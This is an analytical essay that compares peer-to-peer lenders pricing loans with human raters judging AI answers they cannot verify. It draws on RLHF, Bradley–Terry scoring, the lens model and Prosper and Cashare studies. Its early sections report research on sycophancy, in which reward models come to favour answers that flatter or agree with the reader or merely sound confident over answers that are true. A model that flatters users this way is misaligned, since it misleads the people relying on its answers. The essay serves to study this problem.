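# Judging Quality That Cannot Be Checked: What Retail Lenders Suggest About Human Raters of AI Answers

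## Background: lenders and raters who judge what they cannot check

In peer-to-peer lending, private individuals, called retail lenders, each fund part of a stranger's loan through a website, without a bank to decide who deserves one. The first platform, Zopa, opened in Britain in 2005, and others soon followed in the United States and Switzerland. On many of the early sites, lenders looked at a page of facts about the borrower and set the interest rate themselves. Most of them had no training in credit.

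AI developers now give a similar task to raters, people who score or compare the outputs of an AI model, either for pay or as ordinary users casting votes. Typically, a rater reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Developers use these choices to train and rank models. Often the answers are unverifiable, meaning that the rater cannot check them with the time, knowledge and tools available, even if a specialist could check them quickly or later events will show whether they were right.

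Lenders and raters both have to infer a hidden quality from cues, the visible features that seem to go with it, such as whether a borrower owns a home or how long an answer is. Some economists found that retail lenders did this rather sensibly. Whether to expect the same of raters depends on how similar the two jobs are.

### From listing to repayment

*Screening Peers Softly* (Iyer, Khwaja and colleagues, 2016) describes how borrowing worked at Prosper, an American site founded in February 2006. Borrowers wrote a public listing, asked for up to $25,000, chose to run the listing for three to ten days and stated the highest interest rate they would accept. Every loan ran for three years at a fixed rate and without collateral.

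Part of the listing came from Prosper's credit check, which covered past delinquencies, open credit lines, debts and home ownership. Standard financial data from records like these is called hard information. The borrower supplied the rest, which nobody verified. It might include a photograph, an explanation of why they needed the money, or a promise to be reliable. Pictures, stories and other material that is hard to quantify are called soft information. Prosper also sorted borrowers into seven credit categories, from AA at the top to HR ("high risk") at the bottom. Lenders saw the category but not the exact credit score behind it.

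Interest rates were set by a reverse auction, in which lenders competed by offering lower rates. Each lender bid at least $50 and named the lowest rate he or she would accept. Bidding started at the borrower's maximum rate. The loan was made only if the bids covered the sum requested. If they exceeded it, the bids with the lowest rates won, and the highest rate among them became the rate on the loan. For example, suppose a borrower wants $200 at no more than 20%, and five lenders bid $50 each at 9, 11, 12, 14 and 17%. The four lowest bids fill the loan, and the borrower pays 14%. The median funded loan at Prosper attracted 115 bidders, of whom 60 ended up lending.

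The borrower then made monthly payments, which Prosper divided among the lenders in proportion to their bids. If the borrower fell four months behind, Prosper sold the debt to a collection agency and shared out the proceeds. Lenders therefore eventually learned how a loan had turned out. Iyer and colleagues followed the listings posted between February 2007 and October 2008. Of the funded loans, 30.6% defaulted, from 14.7% in category AA to 51.6% in category HR. A default seldom meant a total loss, since borrowers had often repaid part of the money first. Across all funded loans, including those that did not default, an average of 79.7% of the principal was repaid. But lenders funded only 17,212 of the 194,033 listings, and nobody learned whether the borrowers behind the other 91% would have repaid.

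The Swiss platform Cashare also ran reverse auctions, on a much smaller scale. Dietrich and Wernli (2019), in *Determinants of Interest Rates in the P2P Consumer Lending Market*, examined all 665 consumer loans granted there between April 2008 and December 2014 and concluded that lenders priced them systematically. Swiss law at the time allowed no more than 20 lenders per loan, so a Cashare interest rate reflects the judgment of fewer lenders than a typical Prosper rate. Prosper stopped using auctions in December 2010 and began setting rates itself, so the evidence on amateur pricing there covers less than five years, including a financial crisis.

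### From two answers to a trained model

The best-known way to train a model on human judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) describes its main steps. A model that has already learned to imitate good sample answers writes two or more answers to a prompt, and a rater picks the one they prefer. The developer stores the prompt, the answers and the pick, and many such records make up the preference data. The developer then uses this data to train a separate reward model (a "preference model" in the paper), which scores any answer numerically by how likely people are to favour it.

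The raters are not needed after this point. The main model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the main model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Any habits the raters had now affect far more text than they read.

To get from picks to scores, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons in general. It gives each answer a score, s, and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

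P(A beats B) = e^(s_A) / (e^(s_A) + e^(s_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance of winning, and one that scores 2 points higher has an 88% chance. Fitting the model means estimating the scores from raters' choices. If 73 out of 100 raters prefer answer A to answer B, the best-fitting scores put A about 1 point above B.

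A developer may have only one pick for each pair, and the reward model must also score answers that are not in its training data. Training therefore adjusts the whole model to make the picks in the data as probable as possible. For each pair, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the winner. The penalty is 0.31 if the model gave the winner a 73% chance and 1.31 if it gave the winner a 27% chance. Public leaderboards use the same arithmetic to rank whole models, with a single score for each model and each user's vote counted as one match.

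This formula depends only on the difference between scores. Adding 10 to both leaves every probability unchanged, so comparing two wrong answers produces a winner just as comparing two right ones does. The formula has no term for correctness, which raises an answer's score only to the extent that raters notice it and care about it.

A researcher can also find out which cues drive the score by replacing the difference s_A − s_B with a weighted sum of differences in visible features. The weight on a feature, its Bradley–Terry coefficient, shows how far that feature shifts the odds of winning. Sharma and colleagues had a language model code about 15,000 comparisons on 23 features, then fitted a logistic model of this form to estimate how each feature related to the raters' choices. On comparisons held back from the fitting, their model predicted the human pick 71.3% of the time. This was nearly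 as accurate as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data, which reached about 72%.

The companies' own documents show that people still have a part in this. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 (a public account of the models' testing and training) states that workers hired through data platforms help to improve its models through "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a mixture of reward signals, among them correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. An update to GPT-4o in April 2025 added thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users to that mixture. OpenAI gives no figures for the weight of each signal, and it is vaguer about newer models. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists user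 interactions and data made with experienced professionals as training material, which may or may not include ratings. Sharma and colleagues add that some developers also use preference judgements from AI systems.

The question concerns the many answers that cannot be checked automatically, either because no check is possible or because nobody has built one. Examples include advice about a symptom, a summary of a long contract, and an explanation of why a war began. The question excludes answers such as formal proofs and code when a proof checker or test suite can check them. In those cases, a developer can reward the result of the check directly, and a person's impression of the answer hardly matters.

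### Search, experience and credence goods

Economists classify goods by when a buyer learns their quality. Phillip Nelson introduced this classification in 1970, distinguishing search goods, which a buyer can judge by inspecting them before paying, from experience goods, which a buyer can judge only by using them. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added the category that matters most here, credence goods, whose quality the buyer may never learn and has to take on the seller's word. Dulleck and Kerschbamer, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, give clothes as an example of a search good and wine as an example of an experience good. The usual example of a credence good is a repair.

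A car repair is a credence good because the owner can tell whether the car now runs, but not whether it needed a new engine or only an adjustment. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) therefore defines credence goods by the seller's superior knowledge of what the buyer needs. Other economists use the term more broadly for any good whose quality stays hidden after consumption, which is the sense that suits an AI answer. A reader can see that an answer is fluent and addresses the question without knowing whether it is true.

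A loan is closest to an experience good, but the lender may wait up to three years to learn the outcome. Even then, the lender sees only whether the borrower repaid, not how good the loan was. A careful borrower may lose a job and default, and a reckless one may get lucky and repay, so one outcome is weak evidence of whether the rate was fair. A lender who bids $50 on each of a hundred loans has better evidence, because luck affects the average outcome much less.

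An unverifiable answer is a credence good to the person who rates it. The rater chooses between two answers and never learns whether the choice was right. The same answer may be a different kind of good to someone with more knowledge. A tax lawyer, for example, can treat a paragraph on inheritance tax as a search good and reject a bad one on reading it. Medicine offers some indirect evidence that such differences in knowledge matter. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person's probability of undergoing one of seven major operations was a third higher than that of physicians and their families. Physicians' families may differ from other people in health as well as in knowledge, so the gap does not measure unnecessary surgery. But we would expect such a gap if doctors found it harder to sell an unneeded operation to a colleague.

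Markets in credence goods work to some degree when customers have some protection. In their survey of the theory, Dulleck and Kerschbamer found that every model assumed either that the customer can verify what the expert did, as when a mechanic hands over the old part, or that the expert is liable if the problem persists. A rater facing an unverifiable answer has neither protection. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) has already applied the idea of credence goods to the bill for using a language model, though not to the model's answers, because customers who pay by the token (a fragment of text) have trouble verifying the provider's count.

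### The lens model

Comparing the two settings requires a measure of judgement that applies to both. Psychologists have had one, the lens model, since the middle of the last century. It is usually credited to Egon Brunswik, who studied perception, although Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Brunswik's Lens Model* that his colleague Fritz Heider had the idea first. In the model, a judge wants to know some truth, called the criterion, but sees it only through cues, which lie like a lens between the criterion and the judge's verdict.

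The model is useful because it separates two relations for each cue. The first is how strongly the cue relates to the truth, such as how much less often homeowners default. The second is how strongly the cue relates to the verdict, such as how much less interest lenders ask of homeowners. These can differ in strength. Lenders might reward a friendly photograph that has no bearing on repayment, or overlook a dull figure that strongly predicts it.

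Kenneth Hammond extended the model from perception to professional judgement in 1955. He asked ten clinical psychologists to estimate the IQ of 78 patients from four features of their responses to Rorschach inkblots, and compared the estimates with the patients' scores on a standard IQ test. The median psychologist's estimates had a correlation of 0.47 with the scores. Hammond could also examine how heavily each psychologist relied on each feature, and how closely each feature correlated with measured IQ.

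In 1964 several psychologists turned this picture into an equation. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, derive it from two regressions on the same set of cues. One regression predicts the judge's verdicts from the cues, and the other predicts the truth. The equation then reads:

r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1−R_e²)·√(1−R_s²)

- r_a is accuracy, the correlation between the verdicts and the truth.
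- R_s is consistency, the correlation between the verdicts and what the regression on the cues predicts for them. It is high when the judge applies the same weights to the cues every time.
- R_e is the predictability of the truth from the cues. It is a property of the task, and no effort by the judge can change it.
- G is matching, the correlation between the predictions of the two regressions. It equals 1 when the judge weights the cues in the proportions that best predict the truth.
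- C is the correlation between the errors of the two regressions, and the square roots measure how much each regression leaves unexplained. C rises above zero when the judge picks up something true that is missing from the list of cues, or combines the cues in some clever way that a weighted sum cannot express.

In an invented example, two raters, Anna and Ben, score the same few hundred medical answers for correctness. The answers' visible features predict correctness only modestly, so R_e is 0.4. Both raters are fairly steady, with R_s at 0.7, and neither notices anything beyond the listed cues, so C is 0 and the equation's second term is zero. Anna weights the cues exactly as their relation to correctness warrants, so her G is 1 and her accuracy is 1 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. Ben is impressed by length and a confident tone, which have little to do with correctness in this example. His G is 0.25,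 and his accuracy is 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.07.

Anna is four times as accurate as Ben, but their consistency is identical, so someone who had only the cues and the verdicts could not tell which of them to trust. Computing G requires knowing the truth for at least a sample of cases.

More consistency would help Ben very little. If both raters applied their weights perfectly consistently (R_s = 1), Anna's accuracy would reach 0.40 and Ben's 0.10. Psychologists can achieve this consistency by replacing a judge with a regression fitted to that judge's verdicts, which they call bootstrapping. Karelaia and Hogarth report that this improves accuracy on average. Across the studies they collected, the judges averaged 0.55 and their regressions 0.64. A reward model resembles a bootstrapped rater because it averages away much of the random variation in the picks but keeps the weights, whether they are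 Anna's or Ben's. The comparison is loose, since a reward model is not a simple weighted sum and learns from many raters at once, but it suggests why a reward model with little random error can still fail to favor truthful answers.

Soft information can enter through the term in C. Suppose Anna is also good at sensing when an explanation does not hang together, and this raises C to 0.3. The second half of the equation then adds 0.3 × 0.92 × 0.71, or about 0.20, and her accuracy rises from 0.28 to 0.48. A lender who picks up something real in a borrower's story gains in the same way. This lender will look somewhat inconsistent in the regression, since part of the verdict does not follow from the coded cues. A modest R_s can therefore reflect noise or insight, and telling them apart again requires knowing the truth.

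Karelaia and Hogarth pooled 259 judgement tasks from 78 papers and found that people averaged 0.81 for matching and 0.80 for consistency, in tasks whose average predictability was 0.79. The journal version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers a slightly different set of 249 tasks from 86 papers and also reports fairly high accuracy. Matching and consistency had a correlation of 0.42 across the tasks in the 2007 version, so consistency is some evidence of good weighting in tasks like these.

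Raters of unverifiable answers do not have tasks like these. Karelaia and Hogarth had to exclude every study in which the truth was unknown, as it is for these raters, because G cannot be computed without it. They also excluded studies of pooled judgements, a category that includes the lenders' auction. Matching averaged 0.88 in tasks with two or three cues but 0.71 in tasks with more, and a page of prose offers a reader many more than three. For both reasons, it would be rash to assume that raters come near 0.81.

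The studies already mentioned also differ in whether they measure consistency or accuracy. Dietrich and Wernli measured consistency by explaining the interest rates at Cashare from the facts in the listings. Iyer and colleagues measured accuracy by comparing the rates at Prosper with later defaults. The 71.3% that Sharma and colleagues report measures consistency, because it is the share of picks that the features predict, not the share that were right. For a choice between two answers, such percentages replace correlations, but the logic is the same. Sensible-looking weights on the cues make accuracy more plausible but don't establish it.

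The parts of the two settings line up as follows.

| Part | Peer-to-peer loan | AI answer |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Retail lender, with money at stake | Rater, paid for the work or voting as a user |
| Sender | Borrower who writes the listing | Language model that writes the answer |
| Cue | Home ownership, debts, photograph, story | Length, tone, apparent sources, agreement with the reader |
| Verdict | A bid, which the auction combines with others into an interest rate | A pick, which the reward model combines with others into a score |
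| Eventual outcome | Repayment or default within three years, for funded loans only | Correct or not, which the rater may never learn |

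## How Swiss retail lenders turned a few facts into an interest rate

The lenders at Cashare were amateurs who never met their borrowers, yet a regression on a short list of facts accounts for more than half of the variation in the interest rates they set. In the 2019 text of their study, which supplies the figures below, Dietrich and Wernli took this fit as evidence that the lenders were rational. Dietrich and Rey (2020), *What Matters to Individual Investors*, is a later version of the study, posted in March 2020. Its title and abstract were replaced in December 2022 and no longer include the word "rational".

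### The auction and the two equations

Swiss law limited each loan in Cashare's reverse auctions to 20 lenders, so a loan of 10,000 francs required an average of at least 500 francs per lender, whereas a Prosper lender could contribute as little as $50. The law also capped the interest rate at 15%, so lenders who thought a borrower too risky at that rate had to stay out. The market was thin, with 665 loans in 81 months, or about eight a month.

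Dietrich and Wernli explained the rate on each loan with three groups of variables, namely the terms of the loan, the state of the economy at the time, and facts about the borrower. The borrower facts included home ownership, nationality, debts relative to income, sex, marital status and children. In outline, their main equation (the mean equation) reads:

rate = a + b·(loan terms) + c·(economy) + d·(borrower facts) + error

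Each letter from b to d stands for a set of weights, one per variable. A weight measures how much the average rate changes when its variable changes and the others stay the same.

No such equation predicts every rate exactly, and the misses may be larger for some kinds of loan than for others. Dietrich and Wernli therefore added a variance equation, which relates the size of the misses to the characteristics of the loan. Its standard form is:

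ln(variance of the error) = g + h·(characteristics)

Because of the logarithm, each characteristic multiplies the variance by a factor that depends on its weight. If a characteristic has a weight of 0.4, for example, loans with it have e^0.4, or about 1.5, times the variance of other loans. A typical miss of 1.5 percentage points then becomes about 1.8. A large variance means that borrowers who look alike in the data paid quite different rates.

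Cerqueiro, Degryse and Ongena (2007) had already applied this method to professional lenders in *Rules versus Discretion in Loan Rate Setting*, using bank loans to small and medium-sized firms. They interpreted the misses as discretion. In their view, a bank with market power could depart from its usual pricing when that suited it. They found that discretion mattered most when the loan was small and unsecured, and when the firm was small, opaque or far from the lender. It also mattered more in large, highly concentrated banking markets.

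### What each fact was worth

The table gives the main weights in basis points, which are hundredths of a percentage point. The last column is an illustration and not a result of the study. It assumes that a lender loses half the outstanding balance when a borrower defaults, and it uses a rough break-even rule:

extra interest ≈ extra yearly chance of default × share of the balance lost

| Borrower fact | Effect on the rate | Yearly cost on a balance of 10,000 francs | Difference in yearly default risk that would justify it |
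|---|---|---|---|
| Owns a home | −73 | 73 francs less | 1.5 percentage points lower |
| Has a Swiss passport | −54 | 54 francs less | 1.1 points lower |
| Debt-to-income ratio ten points higher | +31 | 31 francs more | 0.6 points higher |
| Unmarried mother, relative to comparable men | +230 | 230 francs more | 4.6 points higher |

Based on these weights, someone who did not own a home needed a debt-to-income ratio about 24 points lower to get the same rate as an otherwise similar homeowner. A foreigner needed a ratio about 17 points lower to get the same rate as a Swiss borrower.

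Before presenting their results, Dietrich and Wernli set out which direction economic reasoning would predict for the variables. The weights on home ownership and debt have the signs a bank's credit officer would expect. This is some evidence that the lenders priced sensibly, since random pricing would often get the direction wrong. But a weight can have the expected sign and still be the wrong size. The discount of 73 basis points for homeowners would have been far too large if they were only 0.2 percentage points less likely to default each year, and too small if they were 5 points less likely.

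The weights also don't show which facts the lenders had in mind. *Peer-To-Peer Loans in Switzerland* (Dreier, 2023) describes what investors on Swiss platforms may see about a loan, including its risk category and purpose and the borrower's occupation, age and rent. Dietrich and Wernli's equations contain none of these. Dreier wrote some years after the last of the 665 loans, but if Cashare's lenders saw similar facts, some may have cared about those instead. Homeowners tend to be older and have steadier jobs, so a lender who looked only at age and occupation would still seem to reward home ownership in the regression.

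### Nationality, sex and discrimination

Dietrich and Wernli attribute the passport premium to the higher unemployment rate among foreigners in Switzerland. A borrower who loses a job may stop paying, and a lender who cannot see how secure the job is may use the average for the group instead. Economists call this statistical discrimination, to distinguish it from charging people more out of dislike.

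The argument supports some premium, but it does not get us to 54 basis points. Unemployment among all foreign residents is a loose guide to the prospects of the few whom Cashare's lenders agreed to fund, because a foreigner with no job or a shaky one would often have failed to get a loan at all. Repayment records would give a better test. If lenders charged foreigners more than their risk warranted, loans to foreigners should have earned more, after defaults, than loans to Swiss borrowers. Dietrich and Wernli report no defaults, and they concede that lenders discriminated to some extent. (Even a premium that matched the risk exactly might strike a careful foreign borrower as unfair, but that is a separate complaint.)

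The unemployment argument does not explain why unmarried mothers paid 2.3 percentage points more than comparable men, a large gap in a market where no rate could exceed 15%. The strain of supporting a child on a single income cannot by itself explain a gap between mothers and fathers, because fathers can face the same strain.

In the revised abstract, Dietrich and Rey instead report that men pay higher rates, "conditional on being married and having children", which reads most naturally as a statement about married fathers. Both findings could be true if unmarried mothers pay more than unmarried fathers while married fathers pay more than married mothers. An equation with one weight for sex would average these two gaps, which might nearly cancel out. Dietrich and Rey suggest that such simplified equations are probably why earlier studies of gender discrimination disagreed.

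However, finding such patterns requires dividing the sample into small groups. Sex, marriage and parenthood divide Cashare's borrowers into eight groups, with an average of about 83 loans each, and some groups must have been much smaller. A few unusual auctions can change an estimate substantially in groups of that size. The figure of 230 basis points therefore deserves less confidence than the weight on home ownership, which draws on the whole sample.

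### Where the fit comes from

Dietrich and Wernli were most impressed by how much of the variation in rates their equation accounted for. They measured this share with the adjusted R², which subtracts a small amount for each variable so that useless ones do not raise it. They built the equation in steps, starting with the loan terms and the economy, then adding the facts about the borrower.

| Loans | Loan terms and economy only | With borrower facts | Gain | Gain as a share of what was still unexplained |
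|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, 2008–2014 | 0.503 | 0.537 | 0.034 | 7% |
| 2008–2012 | 0.482 | 0.540 | 0.058 | 11% |
| 2013–2014 | 0.428 | 0.499 | 0.071 | 12% |

The equation accounts for half of the variation in interest rates before it includes any facts about the borrower. Adding all the borrower facts that Dietrich and Wernli recorded raises that share by 3.4 percentage points. This matters for the comparison with raters because only the borrower facts are clearly cues to hidden quality. Economic conditions are not such cues, since a lender can reasonably charge every borrower less when interest rates fall everywhere, without knowing who will repay. Loan terms are harder to classify. A lender may want a different rate for a longer loan because the money is tied up for longer, but may also take a large request as a sign of trouble.

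The figure of 3.4 points probably understates the contribution of the borrower facts somewhat, because when two groups of variables overlap, the group entered into the equation first gets the credit for what they share. If people with heavy debts tend to request larger loans, for instance, the loan terms, which were entered first, get credit for part of the effect of debt. If Dietrich and Wernli had entered the borrower facts first, those facts would have had a larger share and the loan terms a smaller one.

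Another of Dietrich and Wernli's checks suggests that much of the pricing had nothing to do with the borrower. When they added dummy variables for the year and month of the loan, which let the average rate differ from one date to another, the fit rose from 0.537 to 0.637. That gain of ten percentage points was about three times what the borrower facts had added. Their economic variables had evidently missed something that changed over time, perhaps the supply of lenders. With only eight loans a month, the rate on a loan may have depended a good deal on how many people had money to lend that week.

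Dietrich and Wernli also divided the loans at the end of 2012 and concluded that lenders "become more rational" as the market matured. This is plausible because by 2013 people who had lent in the early years had seen some borrowers repay and others fail. The gain in fit from the borrower facts supports the claim, rising from 5.8 to 7.1 percentage points, but the overall fit fell from 0.540 to 0.499. Lenders may therefore have come to rely more on who the borrower was and less on everything else. However, a change of 1.3 points is small when the two samples together hold only 665 loans, and relying more on borrower facts is an improvement only if lenders gave those facts roughly the right weights.

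The lower overall fit is not enough to show that lenders got worse either, because R² depends on how much the rates vary as well as on how steadily people judge. Suppose lenders follow a fixed rule and typically stray from it by 1.5 percentage points. If the rates the rule prescribes also vary by about 1.5 points, R² is 1.5² / (1.5² + 1.5²), or 0.5. If economic turmoil makes the prescribed rates vary by 3 points, R² rises to 3² / (3² + 1.5²), or 0.8, even though lenders stray from the rule as much as before. The years 2008 to 2012 included a financial crisis, and the two years after them were calmer, so the prescribed rates may have varied less.

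The same arithmetic may explain why, in the table, the borrower facts add more in each period than they do over all seven years. Rates across the full sample also varied because conditions changed over time, so differences between borrowers made up a smaller share of the total variation. The full-sample equation also uses one set of weights for all seven years, though lenders may have changed theirs during that time.

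### Does a good fit make lenders rational?

Dietrich and Wernli infer rationality from the fit and from the signs of the weights. The fit is weak evidence of rationality, because R² measures only how closely rates follow some weighted sum of the variables, whether or not the weights are sensible. If Cashare's lenders had reversed every weight, so that homeowners paid more and people with heavy debts paid less, but had deviated from the rule by the same amounts, R² would have been the same.

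The signs rule out a complete reversal, but lenders may still have given far too much weight to home ownership and far too little to debt. To check, we would need to compare the rates with later defaults, as Iyer and colleagues did for Prosper.

The sample also omits lenders' most negative judgements, because it contains only loans that went through. A borrower whom every lender turned down does not appear, and the legal cap made such refusals more likely. Suppose lenders wanted 14.5% from a homeowner with heavy debts and 15.5% from a non-owner with the same debts. If the cap allowed only the homeowner's loan, the one-point difference would never enter the data. The weights therefore probably understate how strongly lenders reacted to bad signs among the riskiest applicants.

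Cashare may also have screened applicants before the lenders saw them. According to Comparis, a Swiss price-comparison site, Cashare now grades applicants and rejects anyone with a D, E or F. If it did something similar in its early years, the worst risks were already gone, and the lenders' job was easier than it looks from the listing alone.

Dietrich and Wernli's equation explained considerably more of the variation in rates than comparable studies of bank loans had. Dietrich and Rey call this unexpected, since retail lenders have less experience than bankers and see only limited information. But the studies differ too much to rank the lenders by these figures. Dietrich and Wernli studied Swiss consumers in the years around a financial crisis, while Petersen and Rajan (1994), in *The Benefits of Lending Relationships*, used a survey of small American firms, and Cerqueiro and colleagues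 also studied loans to firms. As the arithmetic above shows, R² can differ widely between samples even when the lenders are equally steady.

The fit may have been so good because the investors had so little information. An investor who sees a page of facts has little else to react to, so a researcher with most of the same page can predict the reaction. A bank officer may have known a firm's owner for years, and may price the loan on impressions that researchers have no record of. The officer's rates will then look erratic in a regression, even though the officer may be judging better. Petersen and Rajan also found that close ties to a lender mainly affected whether a firm could get credit, with smaller effects on its price. If bankers use much of what they know to decide whom to refuse, a study of the rates on granted loans will miss a good part of their skill.

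Cerqueiro and colleagues attributed unexplained variation to banks that knew how to use their market power, which is rational for a bank. Since rational bankers can produce a poor fit, a good fit is hardly a sign that amateur lenders are rational.

### What the study measured, in terms of the lens model

The change of wording between versions partly meets these objections. The March 2020 abstract stated that lenders "act rational" and reported discrimination by nationality and gender. In the December 2022 abstract, Dietrich and Rey conclude instead that retail investors "exhibit a strong degree of predictability". The regressions can support a claim of predictability, which corresponds in the lens model to R_s, the consistency of the verdicts.

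R_s is a correlation, equal to the square root of R². For the full equation it is about 0.73, not far below the average of 0.80 that Karelaia and Hogarth found for individual judges. But 0.73 overstates how consistently the lenders judged borrowers, because it includes their response to the economy. If we first remove whatever the loan terms and the economy explain, the correlation between the remaining variation in rates and the borrower facts is only about 0.26 for the whole sample, and about 0.33 and 0.35 for the two periods. The lenders' figures also describe auction outcomes rather than the decisions of single lenders, who may have been less consistent.

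Without data on defaults, we cannot calculate the rest of the lens equation, including how well the facts predicted repayment (R_e), whether lenders weighted them in the right proportions (G), and how accurate the rates were (r_a). The expected signs make it likely that G was above zero, but we can't tell from them whether it was nearer 0.2 or 0.9. The full equation leaves 46% of the variation unexplained, and we don't know how much of that was noise and how much was insight.

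## How well lenders' interest rates predicted default

Prosper's data include a repayment history for every loan, which Dietrich and Wernli did not have for Cashare. Iyer and colleagues could therefore check whether lenders' judgments were accurate as well as consistent. They compared the interest rate on each of the 17,212 funded loans with whether the borrower later defaulted. The data included more than 5,000 defaults.

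### The number lenders could not see

Prosper also gave the researchers each borrower's exact credit score, which the credit bureau Experian had designed to predict default among small, risky borrowers. Lenders saw only the score's category, which usually covered 40 points. A borrower who scored 640 and one who scored 679 both appeared as a C, although the second was less likely to default according to Experian's formula.

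Because lenders never saw the exact score, researchers could use it to test them in two ways. The first was to check whether interest rates predicted default better than the score did. If so, lenders had found useful information that the score missed. The second was to compare rates within a single category. If lenders knew only the category, borrowers at 640 and 679 would pay the same rate on average, so a lower rate at 679 would mean that lenders had inferred part of the difference in scores from the rest of the listing.

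### Lenders against the credit score

Iyer and colleagues made the comparison with the score using the AUC (area under the curve), a standard measure in credit scoring. The AUC is the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen repayer, so guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. For example, suppose two borrowers who later default pay interest rates of 22% and 14%, and three who repay pay 18%, 12% and 10%. The defaulter pays the higher rate in five of the six possible defaulter-repayer pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

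| Predictor of default | AUC | Gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Exact credit score | 0.625 | 0.125 |
| Interest rate set by lenders | 0.682 | 0.182 |
| Statistical model with all standard financial data | 0.710 | 0.210 |
| The same model with other coded facts from the listing | 0.714 | 0.214 |

Iyer and colleagues report that lenders predicted default 45% more accurately than the credit score and achieved 87% of the predictive power of the model with standard financial data. Both figures compare gains over guessing:

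(0.6824 − 0.5) / (0.6254 − 0.5) = 1.45

(0.6824 − 0.5) / (0.7103 − 0.5) = 0.87

The first figure makes the difference sound larger than it is. Given 1,000 pairs of a defaulter and a repayer, the interest rate would put about 682 in the right order and the credit score about 625. The interest rate therefore gets 57 more pairs right, or 9% more if we don't subtract the 500 that guessing would get right. That is still a large improvement by the standards of the credit-scoring industry, where a gain of 0.01 in AUC counts as noteworthy.

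The second figure may understate how well lenders did, because the model had two advantages over them. It used the exact credit score, and the researchers fitted it to the outcomes of a random half of the loans, so it reflected how other loans from the same months had turned out, which no lender could know when bidding. When the researchers instead fitted the model to the first half of the period and predicted defaults in the second, lenders achieved 93% of the model's gain.

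In the lens model, the 87% is roughly accuracy (r_a) divided by task predictability (R_e). If lenders picked up nothing beyond the financial data, matching times consistency (G × R_s) was about 0.87. Neither can exceed 1, so neither was much below 0.87. This translation is rough because an AUC is not a correlation. It also applies to the lenders' pooled judgment in the auction rather than to any one lender. Lenders who learned something from photographs or stories could have reached the same accuracy with poorer weights.

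But nobody predicted default well. The interest rate explained about 8% of the variation in default, and the credit score about 4%. In a regression with an R² of 8%, the average predicted risk is about 36% for loans that later defaulted and about 28% for loans that were repaid. With the credit score alone, the averages are 34% and 29%. Lenders did well relative to what was possible, but the facts in a listing were not enough to predict most of the variation in default.

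High interest rates might also cause defaults by making payments harder to afford, in which case lenders would have partly created the trouble they seemed to predict. Iyer and colleagues tested this at the borders between credit categories. A borrower with a score of 679 is almost the same risk as one with 680, but tends to pay a noticeably higher rate because 679 falls in category C and 680 in category B. If rates caused many defaults, defaults should jump at the border too, and the researchers found no evidence that they did. Their estimate is imprecise, though, and its 95% margin of error allows for causation to explain up to about two-fifths of the link between rates and default.

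### How much of the hidden score lenders inferred

The average interest rate on funded loans fell by 18.3 percentage points from the lowest credit scores to the highest. Lenders saw each borrower's score category but not the exact score. If they had inferred nothing more about the score, the rate would have fallen only at the six borders between categories. It fell by about 2.18 points at each border, or 13.1 points in total. The other 5.2 points came from gradual declines within the categories. As a first estimate, lenders therefore inferred 28% (5.2 / 18.3) of the differences in creditworthiness that the score captures.

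This estimate assumes that the interest rate falls equally fast in every category as scores rise. It also ignores loans that never happened because lenders wanted more than the borrower's maximum rate. Iyer and colleagues relaxed the assumption, included the unfunded listings, and estimated 33%. In a typical category, the rate lenders offered the borrower with the highest score was 1.37 percentage points lower than the rate they offered the borrower with the lowest.

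The researchers also estimated that someone who used the coded facts in the listing perfectly could have inferred 42% of the difference. Lenders inferred about 29% from those facts, or 69% of what was possible, and perhaps another 4% from material the researchers had not coded. The number of current delinquencies helped lenders most, accounting for about a quarter of the total. Recent credit inquiries, the amount overdue, the debt-to-income ratio and the borrower's maximum rate also helped.

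Lenders inferred 45% of the hidden difference in the top category, AA, which spans 140 points rather than 40. Without AA, the overall figure falls from a third to about 26%.

### Why poorer borrowers were harder to judge

Lenders' interest rates predicted default much better among borrowers with good credit than among those with bad credit, as measured by AUC within each category.

| Category | Loans that defaulted | AUC of interest rate | AUC of exact score | AUC of model with standard data |
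|---|---|---|---|---|
| HR | 51.6% | 0.578 | 0.514 | 0.634 |
| E | 42.4% | 0.548 | 0.517 | 0.587 |
| D | 35.6% | 0.592 | 0.534 | 0.631 |
| C | 31.8% | 0.602 | 0.515 | 0.650 |
| B | 30.5% | 0.659 | 0.535 | 0.703 |
| A | 23.4% | 0.734 | 0.511 | 0.741 |
| AA | 14.7% | 0.780 | 0.591 | 0.786 |

The interest rate predicted default better than the exact score in every category, although the gap in category E could be due to chance. The lenders' advantage therefore did not come only from seeing the category, which already contains part of the score.

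Lenders did worse in the lower credit categories partly because default was harder to predict there. Even the statistical model had an AUC of only 0.65 for the four lower categories together, compared with 0.75 for the upper three. Standard financial data were less useful for predicting repayment among people who already had bad credit. But lenders also used the data less effectively in the lower categories, achieving 77% of the model's gain over guessing, compared with 92% in the upper ones.

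Lenders' inference about hidden scores follows the same pattern, at 42% in the upper categories and 24% in the lower. The debt-to-income ratio contributed about ten percentage points of the 42 but almost none of the 24. In the lower categories, lenders even responded to loan size in the opposite direction to the one the hidden scores implied. This was not necessarily a mistake, since a larger loan may be harder to repay whatever the borrower's score.

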